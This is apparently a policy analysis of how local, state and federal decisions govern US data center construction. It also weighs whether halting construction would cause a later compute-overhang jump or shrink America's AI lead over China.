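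Petitions can also run into legal trouble. In Edgerton, Kansas, a town of fewer than 2,000 people, Carrie Schmidt and Kim Twente collected signatures to make the city drop a data center or hold a vote on it. The city sued them, and the developer, DAMAC Digital of the United Arab Emirates, joined the case. The city said the proposal might be an administrative act. Many states let voters decide on laws, such as zoning changes, but not on administrative acts, such as a single permit. In September a judge dismissed the suit because it violated the women's rights to free speech and assembly, but she had yet to rule on whether the petition could go to voters, according to Scripps News' *In Kansas, a data center backlash is uniting voters*.

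The developer also needs electricity. A state commission generally regulates what the local utility charges. In much of the country, a regional grid operator studies whether the high-voltage network can carry the load, under rules that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees. Most of Texas's grid is outside FERC's control, which made it easier for Governor Abbott to pause grid approvals there.

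Backup generators and on-site gas plants need air permits. State agencies usually issue them, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the minimum rules. Opponents can comment on a draft permit or challenge it, as they have over xAI's gas turbines in Memphis. Filling a wetland can also require a federal permit.

| Decision | Who makes it | What a campaign can do | Federal changes since 2025 |
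|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Town or county | Pack hearings, petition for a vote, replace officials | None |
| Electricity rates | Usually a state commission | Argue that the data center should pay | Bill asking states to consider this passed the House |
| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator | File comments with regulators | FERC orders to speed up connections |
| Air permit | Usually a state agency | Comment, appeal, sue | Proposals for earlier construction and less public notice |
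| Use of federal land | Federal agency | Appeal, sue | Agencies are offering land for data centers |

### The July 2025 executive order

Trump set out the administration's approach in the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order he signed on July 23, 2025. A project qualifies for faster treatment if it meets any one of four tests:

- The sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending.
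- It adds more than 100 MW of electricity demand.
- It protects national security.
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

The order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 MW of new power for AI, so every such project automatically passes the second test. All the frontier training campuses listed earlier are far above that size. Power lines, gas turbines and chip factories that serve data centers can qualify too.

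Several sections of Trump's order shorten environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of their major decisions, and Trump told them to find or create categories of action that can skip the full study. He also told them to presume that no study is required when federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost. At chosen federal sites, a single consultation about endangered species would cover ten years of common construction work. The Army would consider a standard nationwide permit for work in wetlands and waterways, and a federal permitting council could publish review schedules and move projects onto a faster track.

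The order doesn't mention zoning, so a county commission can still refuse a data center campus on private land, however quickly federal agencies act. The order helps developers most when they need a federal permit or want to build on federal land.

### Data centers on federal land

Local zoning generally doesn't bind a project on federal land, although state environmental rules may still apply. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), a case about a mine in a national forest, the Supreme Court assumed that federal law overrode the state's land-use plans but allowed California to require an environmental permit.

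The first attempt to put an AI data center on such land went badly. In May 2026 the planning commission of Boulder City, Nevada, recommended rejecting a project on city land by Townsite, an affiliate of a Houston hedge fund. In June the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages much of the federal land in the West, approved the project on a federal site nearby. BLM had granted the site for a solar farm in 2023. According to Groetzinger (2026), writing for a conservation group in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, the agency amended that grant so that Townsite could replace the panels with an 80-acre data center, without a public comment period or a new environmental review.

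Three residents and the Center for Biological Diversity appealed BLM's approval of the data center. KTNV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* reports that the Interior Department's appeals board found the two projects "fundamentally dissimilar" and froze the approval in September, and that BLM then withdrew it to reconsider. In November, nearly 71% of Boulder City voters opposed allowing data centers on a large area of city-owned land. That vote doesn't bind BLM, which could still approve the project after a proper review.

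Groetzinger thinks the legal problem is more basic. The 1976 law that governs BLM lists the uses for which BLM can grant a right-of-way, including pipelines, power lines and roads, but not data centers. BLM would have to rely on a clause covering other facilities "in the public interest", which she says no court has applied to a project like this. BLM normally uses leases for commercial sites such as marinas. If a court agreed with her, BLM could start again using leases, so her argument may only delay these projects.

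BLM records also list pending applications for at least 17 data center campuses and 13 related projects on more than 24,000 acres in six western states, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium*. The largest known proposals include a 3,700-acre campus near Twin Falls, Idaho, and a nuclear-powered complex on roughly 9,000 acres in Utah.

The Department of Energy has gone further with its own land. In July it announced a private development at a former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky, which it expects to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). Brookfield, an investment firm, plans to build a 1.8 GW data center there in phases through 2032 (UA.News, *US announces $100 billion AI energy hub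 in Kentucky*). That would be larger than Colossus 2 is now. But the department is not accepting the proposals it invited for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Pounds reported in August (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). Developers are also working on projects on Army property in Texas and Utah. None of the data centers proposed under the 2025 order appears to be running yet.

The need for new power infrastructure limits how quickly that will change. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* compares 31 candidate sites, most of them federal, and finds that nearly all would need major new power infrastructure to support a gigawatt campus. At that scale, the energy equipment would cost about as much as the data center. In a RAND exercise with 14 people from government and industry, local opposition and lawsuits grew into a crisis that threatened a federally approved site. An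 exercise can't show how likely that is, but Boulder City residents have already stopped one approval.

### Air permits and public notice

In May 2026, EPA proposed letting developers start work that causes no emissions before they receive an air permit for a major source of pollution, according to the law firm Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026). This work could include wiring, piping and cement pads. Deceleration's *Data Centers Could Start Construction Before Receiving Air Permits* warns that the change would increase pressure on regulators to approve the permit. That seems plausible, since a refusal would leave the developer with a half-built site and large losses to complain about.

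Jones (2026) reports in *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* that EPA issued guidance in July that its Acid Rain Program doesn't apply to power plants with no connection to the public grid. This helps developers who build their own gas plants.

Another proposal could make it harder for residents to organize. EPA wants to stop requiring states to notify the public and invite comments before they issue permits for "minor" sources of air pollution. In Marketplace's *Proposed EPA rollbacks could nix public comment requirements for data centers* (2026), Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center calls the label misleading because large facilities can qualify by agreeing to limit their emissions. EPA says that emission standards would stay the same and that states could choose their own process. It expects to finish the rule next year, according to Boston 25 News' *EPA proposal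 could leave the public in the dark*.

Under EPA's proposals, residents in some states could lose early warning of a project, while others would notice no change. None of the proposals would force a state to issue a permit. Texas, for example, could keep its halt on environmental permits even if EPA adopted them all.

### Grid connections

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for connecting data centers and other large users, or propose better ones. FERC wanted faster studies and protection for other customers from the cost of new lines. It said the orders did not intrude on states' power over retail electricity and the siting of power plants. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the orders did less than the administration had wanted.

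In October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of a plan by PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia and Pennsylvania. PJM had wanted to cut power to large users that did not bring matching new generation. FERC said this intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

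All six operators have since proposed new rules, but these differ by region and leave siting to the states, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). Under its proposal, PJM would study large loads and new power plants together in 12 months, about half the time it takes now. PJM expects to open the first application window in late November 2027 (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, 2026), so the first studies would finish around the end of 2028.

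Faster grid connections would weaken local campaigns indirectly. If the wait for a new connection becomes much shorter, a county's refusal will harm the developer less, even though the county keeps the same legal power.

### States that overrule towns and states that stop building

Utah's Stratos project is the clearest reported case of a state pushing a project past local objections, but even there the county commission approved it, so the state did not have to overrule a refusal. Developers can also go to court, as they did in Saline Township, Michigan.

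State officials have also stopped projects that some towns may want. Governor Hochul's order in New York and Governor Abbott's in Texas both rely on approvals the state controls, so neither governor has to change local zoning. A town that wants a 100 MW data center can zone the land for it, but the developer can't build without state permits or grid approval.

Pauses like these are easy to start and end. Hochul's lasts until July 2027 unless the state extends it. New York legislators are considering a statewide ban, which would be harder to undo because it would be a law. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa will inherit Abbott's measures in January, when the legislature also begins a regular session of at most 140 days. If lawmakers pass nothing in that session, the rules would depend on the governor and state agencies until the next regular session in 2029, unless she called a special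 session. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

The November elections make it less likely that many states will soon force data centers on unwilling towns. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor that the Associated Press had identified, 32 supported tighter rules on data centers and 12 supported bans or moratoriums, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Data centers become a political flashpoint after midterms*. This group is broader than the nine states Cleanview counts, and "tighter rules" may mean only that companies pay for their own power lines. A governor could impose such rules and still expect counties to accept the projects.

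### What Congress and the White House have done since the midterms

Federal officials have mostly relied on persuasion. On November 19 an adviser at the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency described guidance on data centers that each state could adopt or ignore. Earlier, Trump had said, "You have to convince your community." But he and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum have also promoted building data centers on federal land, partly to get around state and local opposition, according to American Journal News.

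Democrats are trying to stop this use of federal land. Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced a bill on November 11 that would stop data center projects on land run by the Interior Department or the Forest Service unless Congress approved them (TechRadar's *'Public lands belong in public hands'*). It wouldn't cover the Energy Department's site in Paducah or the Army's land. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, who will chair the Senate's energy committee, is preparing her own bill.

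Some Republicans also want to protect local control. Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania proposed a bill in June that would shield towns and counties from developers' lawsuits when they reject data centers, according to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan's Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026). A law like that might have changed the result in Saline Township.

AT&T executive Giulia McHenry came closest to calling for overriding the states by supporting federal permitting rules that would supersede conflicting state requirements. She praised a permitting bill that passed a Senate procedural vote on November 9 and would also make data centers pay for the transmission upgrades they need (Saxena, 2026, *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*). Congress has already limited local power over other infrastructure. Since 1996, towns have been unable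 to refuse a cell tower over the health effects of its radio signals if the signals meet federal limits. In 2005, Congress gave FERC exclusive authority to approve sites for liquefied natural gas terminals on land.

Critics of data centers also want to move some decisions to Washington. In September, the House voted 417–3 for a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centers the full cost of new infrastructure, though states could still decline to do so. A bill from Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio would go further by giving FERC sole authority over the rates that many utilities charge data centers above 50 MW (Broadband Breakfast (2026), in *Rep. Greg Landsman Wants Federal Rules on Data Center Power Costs*). Landsman plans to include this proposal in one large data center bill next year, along with rules on water and secret agreements (Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Landsman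 Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). Residents might get lower electricity bills, but state campaigners would lose influence over the rates data centers pay.

Local power over zoning will probably last at least until January 2029, when the incoming Congress's term ends. A bill to override it would need Democratic votes, and Democrats have just won an election by promising more restrictions. The present Congress could still change the permitting bill, but it has only a few weeks left before its term ends in early January. Federal land and faster grid connections will give developers more alternatives by 2029, so a county's refusal may matter less by then even if nobody overrides it.

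### Would local victories lead Congress to override state rules on AI models?

Republicans tried to override state rules on AI before data centers became a major election issue. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order telling his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws. The industry was complaining about differing state rules on AI, and it would have that complaint without any fights over data centers.

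In his December order, Trump told the drafters not to override state laws on data center infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. A federal law like this would let a county keep rejecting data centers but could stop its state from requiring safety tests of frontier models. Most people fighting a local project would lose nothing under such a law, so AI safety advocates couldn't count on them to oppose it.

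The campaigns might still help by making politicians more protective of state power in general. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, for example, has dismissed the Republicans' bill on electricity costs as a way to make voters forget that the party "spent the entire term trying to stop states from regulating AI". But Democrats who want data centers to pay their own way will have to negotiate with Trump, who can veto any bill. He could offer them strict rules on power bills and local consent in exchange for a single national law on AI models. An advocate who joins a campaign could ask its leaders to oppose that trade before anyone offers it, while those leaders still want help.

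## Would delayed construction lead to a sudden jump later?

A delay does little good if companies quickly make up the lost progress afterwards. Some people who fear catastrophe from AI oppose a pause because they worry about a compute overhang, in which unused chips, power and better algorithms build up and let AI systems improve suddenly once the restriction ends. This is a serious objection to halting training, but a weaker one to halting construction, because companies probably couldn't build fast enough afterwards to catch up within a year.

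### Where the argument comes from

The term originally meant that a new algorithm suddenly gets far more out of existing computers, according to LessWrong's reference entry *Computing overhang*. If human-level AI turned out to need only a small fraction of the available hardware, people could run a huge number of copies at once. The entry refers readers to *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012), which reviews the evidence that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI. This older version of the argument favors opponents of data centers, since fewer data centers would mean fewer copies.

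The newer version became prominent in 2023. After the Future of Life Institute's open letter that March called for a six-month pause, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI. Scott Alexander reports in *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that none of the participants would defend the simple six-month pause, although many had signed the letter.

Alexander argues that AI improves partly because researchers find better algorithms and partly because chips get faster and cheaper. A pause in training would slightly slow work on algorithms but wouldn't slow improvements in chips. When the pause ended, every company would rush to train on the better chips, and six months of progress would arrive in one jump. He thinks gradual progress is safer because developers can find and fix problems in simpler systems first.

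Nora Belrose estimated in *AI pause will likely backfire* that hardware alone would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. This assumes that the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling about every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. Governments could shrink the jump by lifting the pause slowly, but she doubted they would manage it. Matthew Barnett warned in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that capabilities could jump "almost overnight", and that a longer pause would make this worse.

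### Halting training and halting construction

In the 2023 versions, companies keep installing chips while a rule stops them from using those chips for bigger training runs. When the rule ends, the chips are already running in data centers, so a company only has to start training.

During a construction halt, existing data centers keep running, so companies can use a better algorithm as soon as someone finds it, but they have far fewer places to install new chips. They can save money, sign power contracts and order equipment, and some might store chips. None of this improves a model until someone finishes a building and connects it to power.

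Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that there is little or no compute overhang today, because chips and infrastructure hold AI back more than a lack of ideas does. He counts this among the lucky features of the current situation that a pause would put at risk. A construction halt would keep the overhang small while it lasted, since it would make chips in working data centers even scarcer, but the risk of a sudden jump would come when the halt ended.

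### A worked example

At the illustrative rates used earlier, hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows 7.5-fold a year. If construction stopped completely for a year, hardware would not grow, and effective compute would grow only 3-fold that year.

What happens in the second year depends on how companies recover from the delay. *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, describes two simple possibilities. Companies could catch up with the path they would have followed, or they could resume their old pace and stay behind. The paper puts the actual outcome somewhere between the two.

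| Scenario | Growth in first year | Growth in second year | Total after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 7.5-fold | 7.5-fold | 56-fold |
| Construction halt, full catch-up in the second year | 3-fold | 19-fold | 56-fold |
| Construction halt, catch-up spread over two years | 3-fold | 12-fold | 36-fold |
| Construction halt, old pace resumes | 3-fold | 7.5-fold | 22.5-fold |
| Training halt, companies keep installing chips | none | 56-fold | 56-fold |

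The 19-fold figure assumes that hardware grows 6.25-fold, which is two years' growth at once, while algorithms triple as usual. A training halt would produce a much bigger jump, and the first 7.5-fold increase would arrive as soon as companies finished their first new training runs.

Even with full catch-up, a construction halt would leave AI no more advanced than it would have been without one. Companies would make about six and a half months of normal progress in the first year and seventeen and a half months in the second. Safety researchers would gain time with weaker systems and lose the same amount of time with stronger ones, which is a net loss if, as Belrose believes, they learn much more from advanced models. If progress instead resumed at its old pace, they would gain the extra months with weaker systems without losing any time with stronger ones.

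Most campaigns are too small to cause a worrying jump later. The moratoriums that SemiAnalysis audited would block about 6% of a year's new compute. If companies made up the whole shortfall the following year, effective compute would grow 7.8-fold instead of 7.5-fold. The jump can't be larger than the shortfall, so critics can't consistently claim that the campaigns would barely slow AI but cause a dangerous jump.

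### How uncertain the growth rates are

The hardware figure is close to recent estimates. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant.

The total stock of chips has grown faster than that. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, a January 2026 summary of Epoch's work, puts the growth at 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. Individual developers' computing power can grow faster than the industry's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025.

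Progress in algorithms is harder to measure. Epoch AI finds that the cost of getting a fixed level of performance from a language model has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, but cheaper chips contribute to that. But if companies catch up fully in one year, they add one extra year of hardware growth, so that year's jump is 2.5 times as large as a normal year's, however fast algorithms improve. With the January estimate, it would be 2.7 to 4.1 times as large.

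Belrose's figure for chips implies that the computing power each dollar buys grows only about 1.3-fold a year. If that still roughly holds, most of the recent growth in computing power has come from companies buying more chips. To catch up after a delay, they would need to spend two years' budget in one.

### Could companies catch up in a year?

Companies would want to catch up quickly after a delay. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. A company should therefore be willing to pay at least double the usual American power price to open a year sooner.

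Financing may not stop them either. In August, Epoch AI judged it unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier compute. But Epoch had found in June that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. Those companies have less room to double their spending suddenly than they had a few years ago, and November's fall in share prices won't have helped.

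The supply of chips after the halt depends on how many the factories make during it. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything AI needs, so companies would invest less in chip design, chip production and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Chips already in production would still arrive for a while, and companies have stockpiled chips before, as Fortune's *The AI frenzy could fall flat as companies hoard chips* (2024) described. But stored chips lose value as better ones come out, and Nvidia has recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin.

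Companies would probably prefer to replace older chips in their existing buildings with new ones. Many local moratoriums on new data centers would allow this, so computing capacity would keep growing during the halt and there would be less to catch up on afterward. The Sanders bill also bans upgrades, which could prevent this.

Other companies might sell or install their chips abroad. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI, so other countries would struggle to find room for all the diverted chips. The Sanders bill's export ban would block most of these transfers. That would help prevent foreign rivals from catching up, but it would also leave more chips for American companies to install quickly later, unless chip makers cut production.

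The leading developers could also respond to a shortage by outbidding other users for chips that are already running, since they use less than half of the world's AI compute. Their training runs would then keep growing during the halt, which would shrink both the delay and the later jump.

Construction is the tightest limit on how fast companies could catch up after a halt. Based on SemiAnalysis's forecasts for the leading states, blocking everything due in 2027 would leave companies with 96 GW to finish in 2028, about 1.5 times the capacity of all the data centers now operating in the country. Some construction workers would also have found other jobs during the halt.

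If a halt froze half-built sites, many of them could restart on the same day once it ended. Catching up would more plausibly take two or three years than one, and growth would probably be fastest early on, as companies finished those sites.

### Better algorithms without more chips

The example assumes that algorithms improve just as quickly when the supply of chips stops growing. They would probably improve more slowly, because researchers need chips to train models and test their ideas. AI Impacts also notes that some improvements become possible, or worthwhile, only at larger scale. It doubts that laboratories could simply move staff from scaling up training to finding better algorithms.

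If algorithms improved only 2-fold during the halt, companies would make about four months of normal progress that year instead of six and a half, so the delay would be longer. But researchers might build up a backlog of untested ideas. If the chips and all the postponed improvements arrived in the second year, effective compute would grow 28-fold. So the more AI research depends on compute, the longer the delay and the larger the possible jump.

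If AI systems took over AI research, progress could accelerate on the chips companies already have. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that each improvement might then speed up the next by enough to overcome diminishing returns. This scenario is close to the older meaning of overhang. A construction halt would do much less to slow such progress, and would help mainly by keeping the stock of chips smaller.

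### Has this happened with other technologies?

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* describes a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case where an outside event stopped progress and rapid catch-up followed. The search found no good example.

The closest historical example of such a jump was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and significant progress didn't resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Aircraft makers had developed jet engines in the meantime, so record-breakers suddenly had much better engines available. The record then rose very quickly for two years but never quite returned to the old trend.

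Catch-up should be harder for AI than for fast cars. Record-breaking cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the engines improved without them. But AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a halt would discourage investment in chips. Investors and skilled workers might also leave the field during a ban and return slowly. Still, few of these technologies had inputs improving as fast as AI's, so the lack of precedent is only moderate evidence.

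The post also points out that governments seldom end restrictions completely. After scientists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, they replaced the pause with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the pause.

### How the halt ends

AI Impacts argues that overhang matters only if a restriction ends suddenly or companies get around it. A ban could end suddenly if it expires, if the government repeals it after a rival's breakthrough or if a court strikes it down. AI Impacts suggests gradually raising a limit on training instead of removing it all at once. A government could do the same for construction by allowing a set amount of new capacity each year and raising that amount on a published schedule.

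Hochul's pause in New York has an expiry date, but it covers too little capacity to cause a noticeable jump. Under the Sanders bill, the national halt would end only when Congress passed the laws the bill requires, and those laws' conditions on new data centers would slow construction afterward. The most dangerous way for the halt to end would be for Congress to abandon it during a recession without passing those laws, because companies could then build without those conditions.

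### Replies from supporters of a pause

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, which supports a pause, argues that overhang "doesn't really matter that much" because progress will speed up far more once companies take humans out of AI research. If that is right, one extra year of hardware growth would be a small part of the danger. But nobody has yet observed an acceleration of that size, and anyone who doubts it will happen has more reason to worry about overhang.

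*Against "argument from overhang risk"* also makes an argument that doesn't depend on this prediction. An overhang leaves safety researchers with less time only if companies use it to advance through the same levels of capability faster than they otherwise would have. Many people who worry about overhang already expect the final approach to superintelligence to take only a couple of years, so a halt would shorten that time much only if companies used up the overhang within months, or a year at most. The construction figures make that unlikely.

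A commenter on Belrose's post agreed that a fast jump is more likely if governments stop AI temporarily and then remove all limits, but disputed that anyone was proposing this. Most advocates of a pause want lasting rules to follow it. This objection is weaker for data center campaigns, because their moratoriums often end without any rule on AI models.

Leicht's worry is different. In his reply to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, he predicts that a pause would badly damage today's AI companies without ending the pursuit of advanced AI. Other people would look for methods that need less hardware and are harder for governments to track. A long pause would give them more reason to look, though he offers no evidence that such methods exist.

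### What to do with the time

Nat Purser asked in Asterisk what supporters of the Sanders bill plan to do with the extra time. She would rather have Congress create an AI safety institute with the power to require evaluations of frontier models, and pass whistleblower protections for workers who notice dangers. Neither measure requires a construction halt, but a delay would give the institute more time to hire staff and develop tests before more capable models arrive.

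Alexander says a pause could be used to research how to control AI and to prepare governments and society for it. The research would benefit most from a pause just before AI becomes dangerous, when the models are most informative. Campaigners can't time a construction halt that well. Even the fastest large sites take more than a few months to build, so a ban on new sites would affect the supply of compute mainly a year or two later, however capable AI systems were by then. A halt would also make computing time more expensive for safety researchers, who might have to compete for it with paying customers and the next large training run.

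Getting governments ready doesn't require such careful timing, but it takes longer than five and a half months. The European Union needed about three years to agree on its AI Act. A short delay could still help if a legislature already had a bill on AI models close to passing.

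## Would fewer American data centers help China?

Local campaigns are too small to end the United States' lead over China in AI. A national halt could erase much of that lead within a year, and the size of the loss would depend mostly on whether China could buy American chips in the meantime.

### The race objection

People who make this objection argue that campaigns and moratoriums would slow data center construction in the United States while China keeps building, which would shrink the American lead in compute and therefore in AI models. They say that with a smaller lead, American developers would feel less able to hold back a risky model, or the Chinese government would get powerful AI first.

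Industry groups talk mostly about construction. Chuck Flint runs the Coalition for Affordability & Prosperity, which opposes data center regulation. He asked the chairs of the congressional intelligence committees to investigate foreign efforts aimed at "decelerating the construction of" data centers, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*. In June the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers about similar efforts by China, Russia and Iran.

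A columnist on the website Freedom Bunker argues that fewer American data centers would help China. He writes that Chinese companies can finish a 100 MW data center in under 12 months, compared with about 24 in the United States, and that China's total capacity will grow from 32 GW to 40 GW during 2026. He mainly fears that a smaller American lead in AI would weaken military deterrence, because AI already improves targeting and electronic warfare.

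AI safety advocates who share the objection worry more about who builds advanced AI and how carefully. Some would rather it were built by companies that employ safety researchers, in a country with elections and a free press. Others fear that a halt would let slower developers catch up and release dangerous models that anyone can download. Advocates can share these fears but doubt that blocking data centers would shrink the American lead by much.

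### Chips limit China more than buildings do

The United States has far more AI compute than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. According to the Freedom Bunker column, the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. So the lead grew while the campaigns spread, although most of those chips probably went into buildings that companies had started before the backlash.

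Estimates for China are less certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because little information is public. In an older Epoch AI dataset of large chip clusters, China's share was 15% in May 2025.

According to the column, China's industry ministry reports that the country's AI computing capacity rose 146% in a year, or about 2.5-fold. That would roughly match the recent growth in worldwide sales of AI compute, so China would be keeping up but not catching up. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports slower forecasts from the research firm IDC, which imply growth of less than 1.4-fold a year from 2025 to 2028.

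China's main problem is getting chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026. Together they will have about as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Nvidia's output this year will equal about 23 million H100s. Even using the estimates in Epoch's range most favorable to Huawei, its total is only 6% of Nvidia's.

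Two shortages explain most of this, and American export controls (government limits on selling advanced technology abroad) contribute to both. Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data. Its manufacturer, SMIC, also can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's supplier does. Epoch thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory.

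According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW of computing equipment, about 14% as much as Colossus 2 in Memphis. But it has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, or about half as much per megawatt.

At that rate, Huawei's entire 2026 output would fill less than 2 GW of data centers, while the column forecasts that China will add 8 GW this year. Much of the 8 GW will presumably serve ordinary computing, and China has other sources of chips. Still, building data centers faster would do little for Chinese AI developers unless they also got more chips.

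China could get AI chips from abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country.

Legal sales could add far more. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about as much computing power as an H100, so those sales would provide more than three times as much compute as Huawei's output this year.

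Chips are scarce in the United States too. The Freedom Bunker columnist says electric power and politics hold America back, but *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington defense think tank CNAS, calls chip production a binding constraint on the buildout.

According to the think tank IFP, Nvidia reportedly moved some production from H200s to its newest chips because American customers wanted the new chips so badly. If those customers had nowhere to install them, Nvidia would have more reason to make H200s for China and to lobby for permission to sell them, a risk the columnist misses. Blocking American data centers would help China most if Washington also loosened its export controls.

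### How much the lead would shrink

A simple calculation shows how much the size of the slowdown matters. It starts with the United States having 7.2 times as much AI compute as China, based on Epoch's shares. It assumes that American compute would normally grow 2.5-fold in a year and that data centers blocked by campaigns are not built elsewhere.

The table uses two growth rates for China. The slower one, 1.5-fold, is roughly how much the stock of chips already in the country would grow with Huawei's 2026 output, plus a little from smaller manufacturers and smuggling. The faster one, 2.5-fold, is the ministry's figure.

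| American construction over one year | US lead if China grows 1.5-fold | US lead if China grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 12 times | 7.2 times |
| 6% blocked (the moratoriums SemiAnalysis audited) | 11.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 30% blocked (a year-long halt in Texas) | 9.8 times | 5.9 times |
| Everything blocked (a national halt) | 4.8 times | 2.9 times |

The existing moratoriums hardly matter in either case. If China depends mainly on Huawei, the American lead would grow even during a year-long halt in Texas. But if a national halt lasted a second year and China's compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the two countries would have almost equal compute. If China actually started with a 15% share, every lead in the table would be a third smaller.

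The Sanders bill would make the slower Chinese growth rate more likely, because its export ban would cover H200s and almost every other AI chip that American companies sell to China. The Freedom Bunker columnist says Beijing would be "delighted" to supply the countries the ban cut off. China would struggle to supply them soon, because Huawei can't make enough chips even for China.

Nat Purser makes a better objection in Asterisk. She thinks export controls protect the American lead in the short run but encourage China to develop more efficient chips and its own supply chain. She doesn't want Washington to use up that advantage making other countries adopt American labor and environmental rules. Huawei plans to stack layers of processors to make up for its weaker manufacturing, though Epoch doesn't expect the first AI chip built this way until 2030. A one-year halt would end long before then,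 but the halt in the Sanders bill has no end date.

### The gap between models

America's lead in models is much smaller than its lead in compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, performs about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so anyone can download it.

Other tests make the gap look even smaller. The website *US vs China*, which draws on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in March, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. But that figure comes from a leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer, and they may not notice the differences that matter most for hard technical work.

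Six months is still much longer than the delay local campaigns could cause. In the earlier model, the audited moratoriums would delay American AI by 3 to 15 days. If algorithms kept improving at the illustrative rate, a year-long national halt would delay it by about five and a half months, which is nearly the whole lead in cybersecurity.

Chinese developers might slow down too. They have kept within months of the leaders with a fraction of the compute, which suggests that they learn a lot from American research and models. If so, they would have less to learn from while American developers were delayed. Nobody knows how much of their progress depends on this, so the five and a half months is best read as the most China could gain from a one-year halt at those growth rates.

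Compute also matters after training. A country with seven times as much compute can run many more copies of a model for research, business or war. China could build a model as good as the best American one and still be unable to use it as widely.

### Would a lead pay for caution?

The race objection depends on somebody using the American lead to be careful. But American companies also compete with each other. Being seven months ahead of China doesn't give OpenAI any extra time over Google or Anthropic, so a company that slows down alone risks falling behind the others. A lead over China would be valuable if the government made them all wait while outsiders tested a model, but no federal law requires that now.

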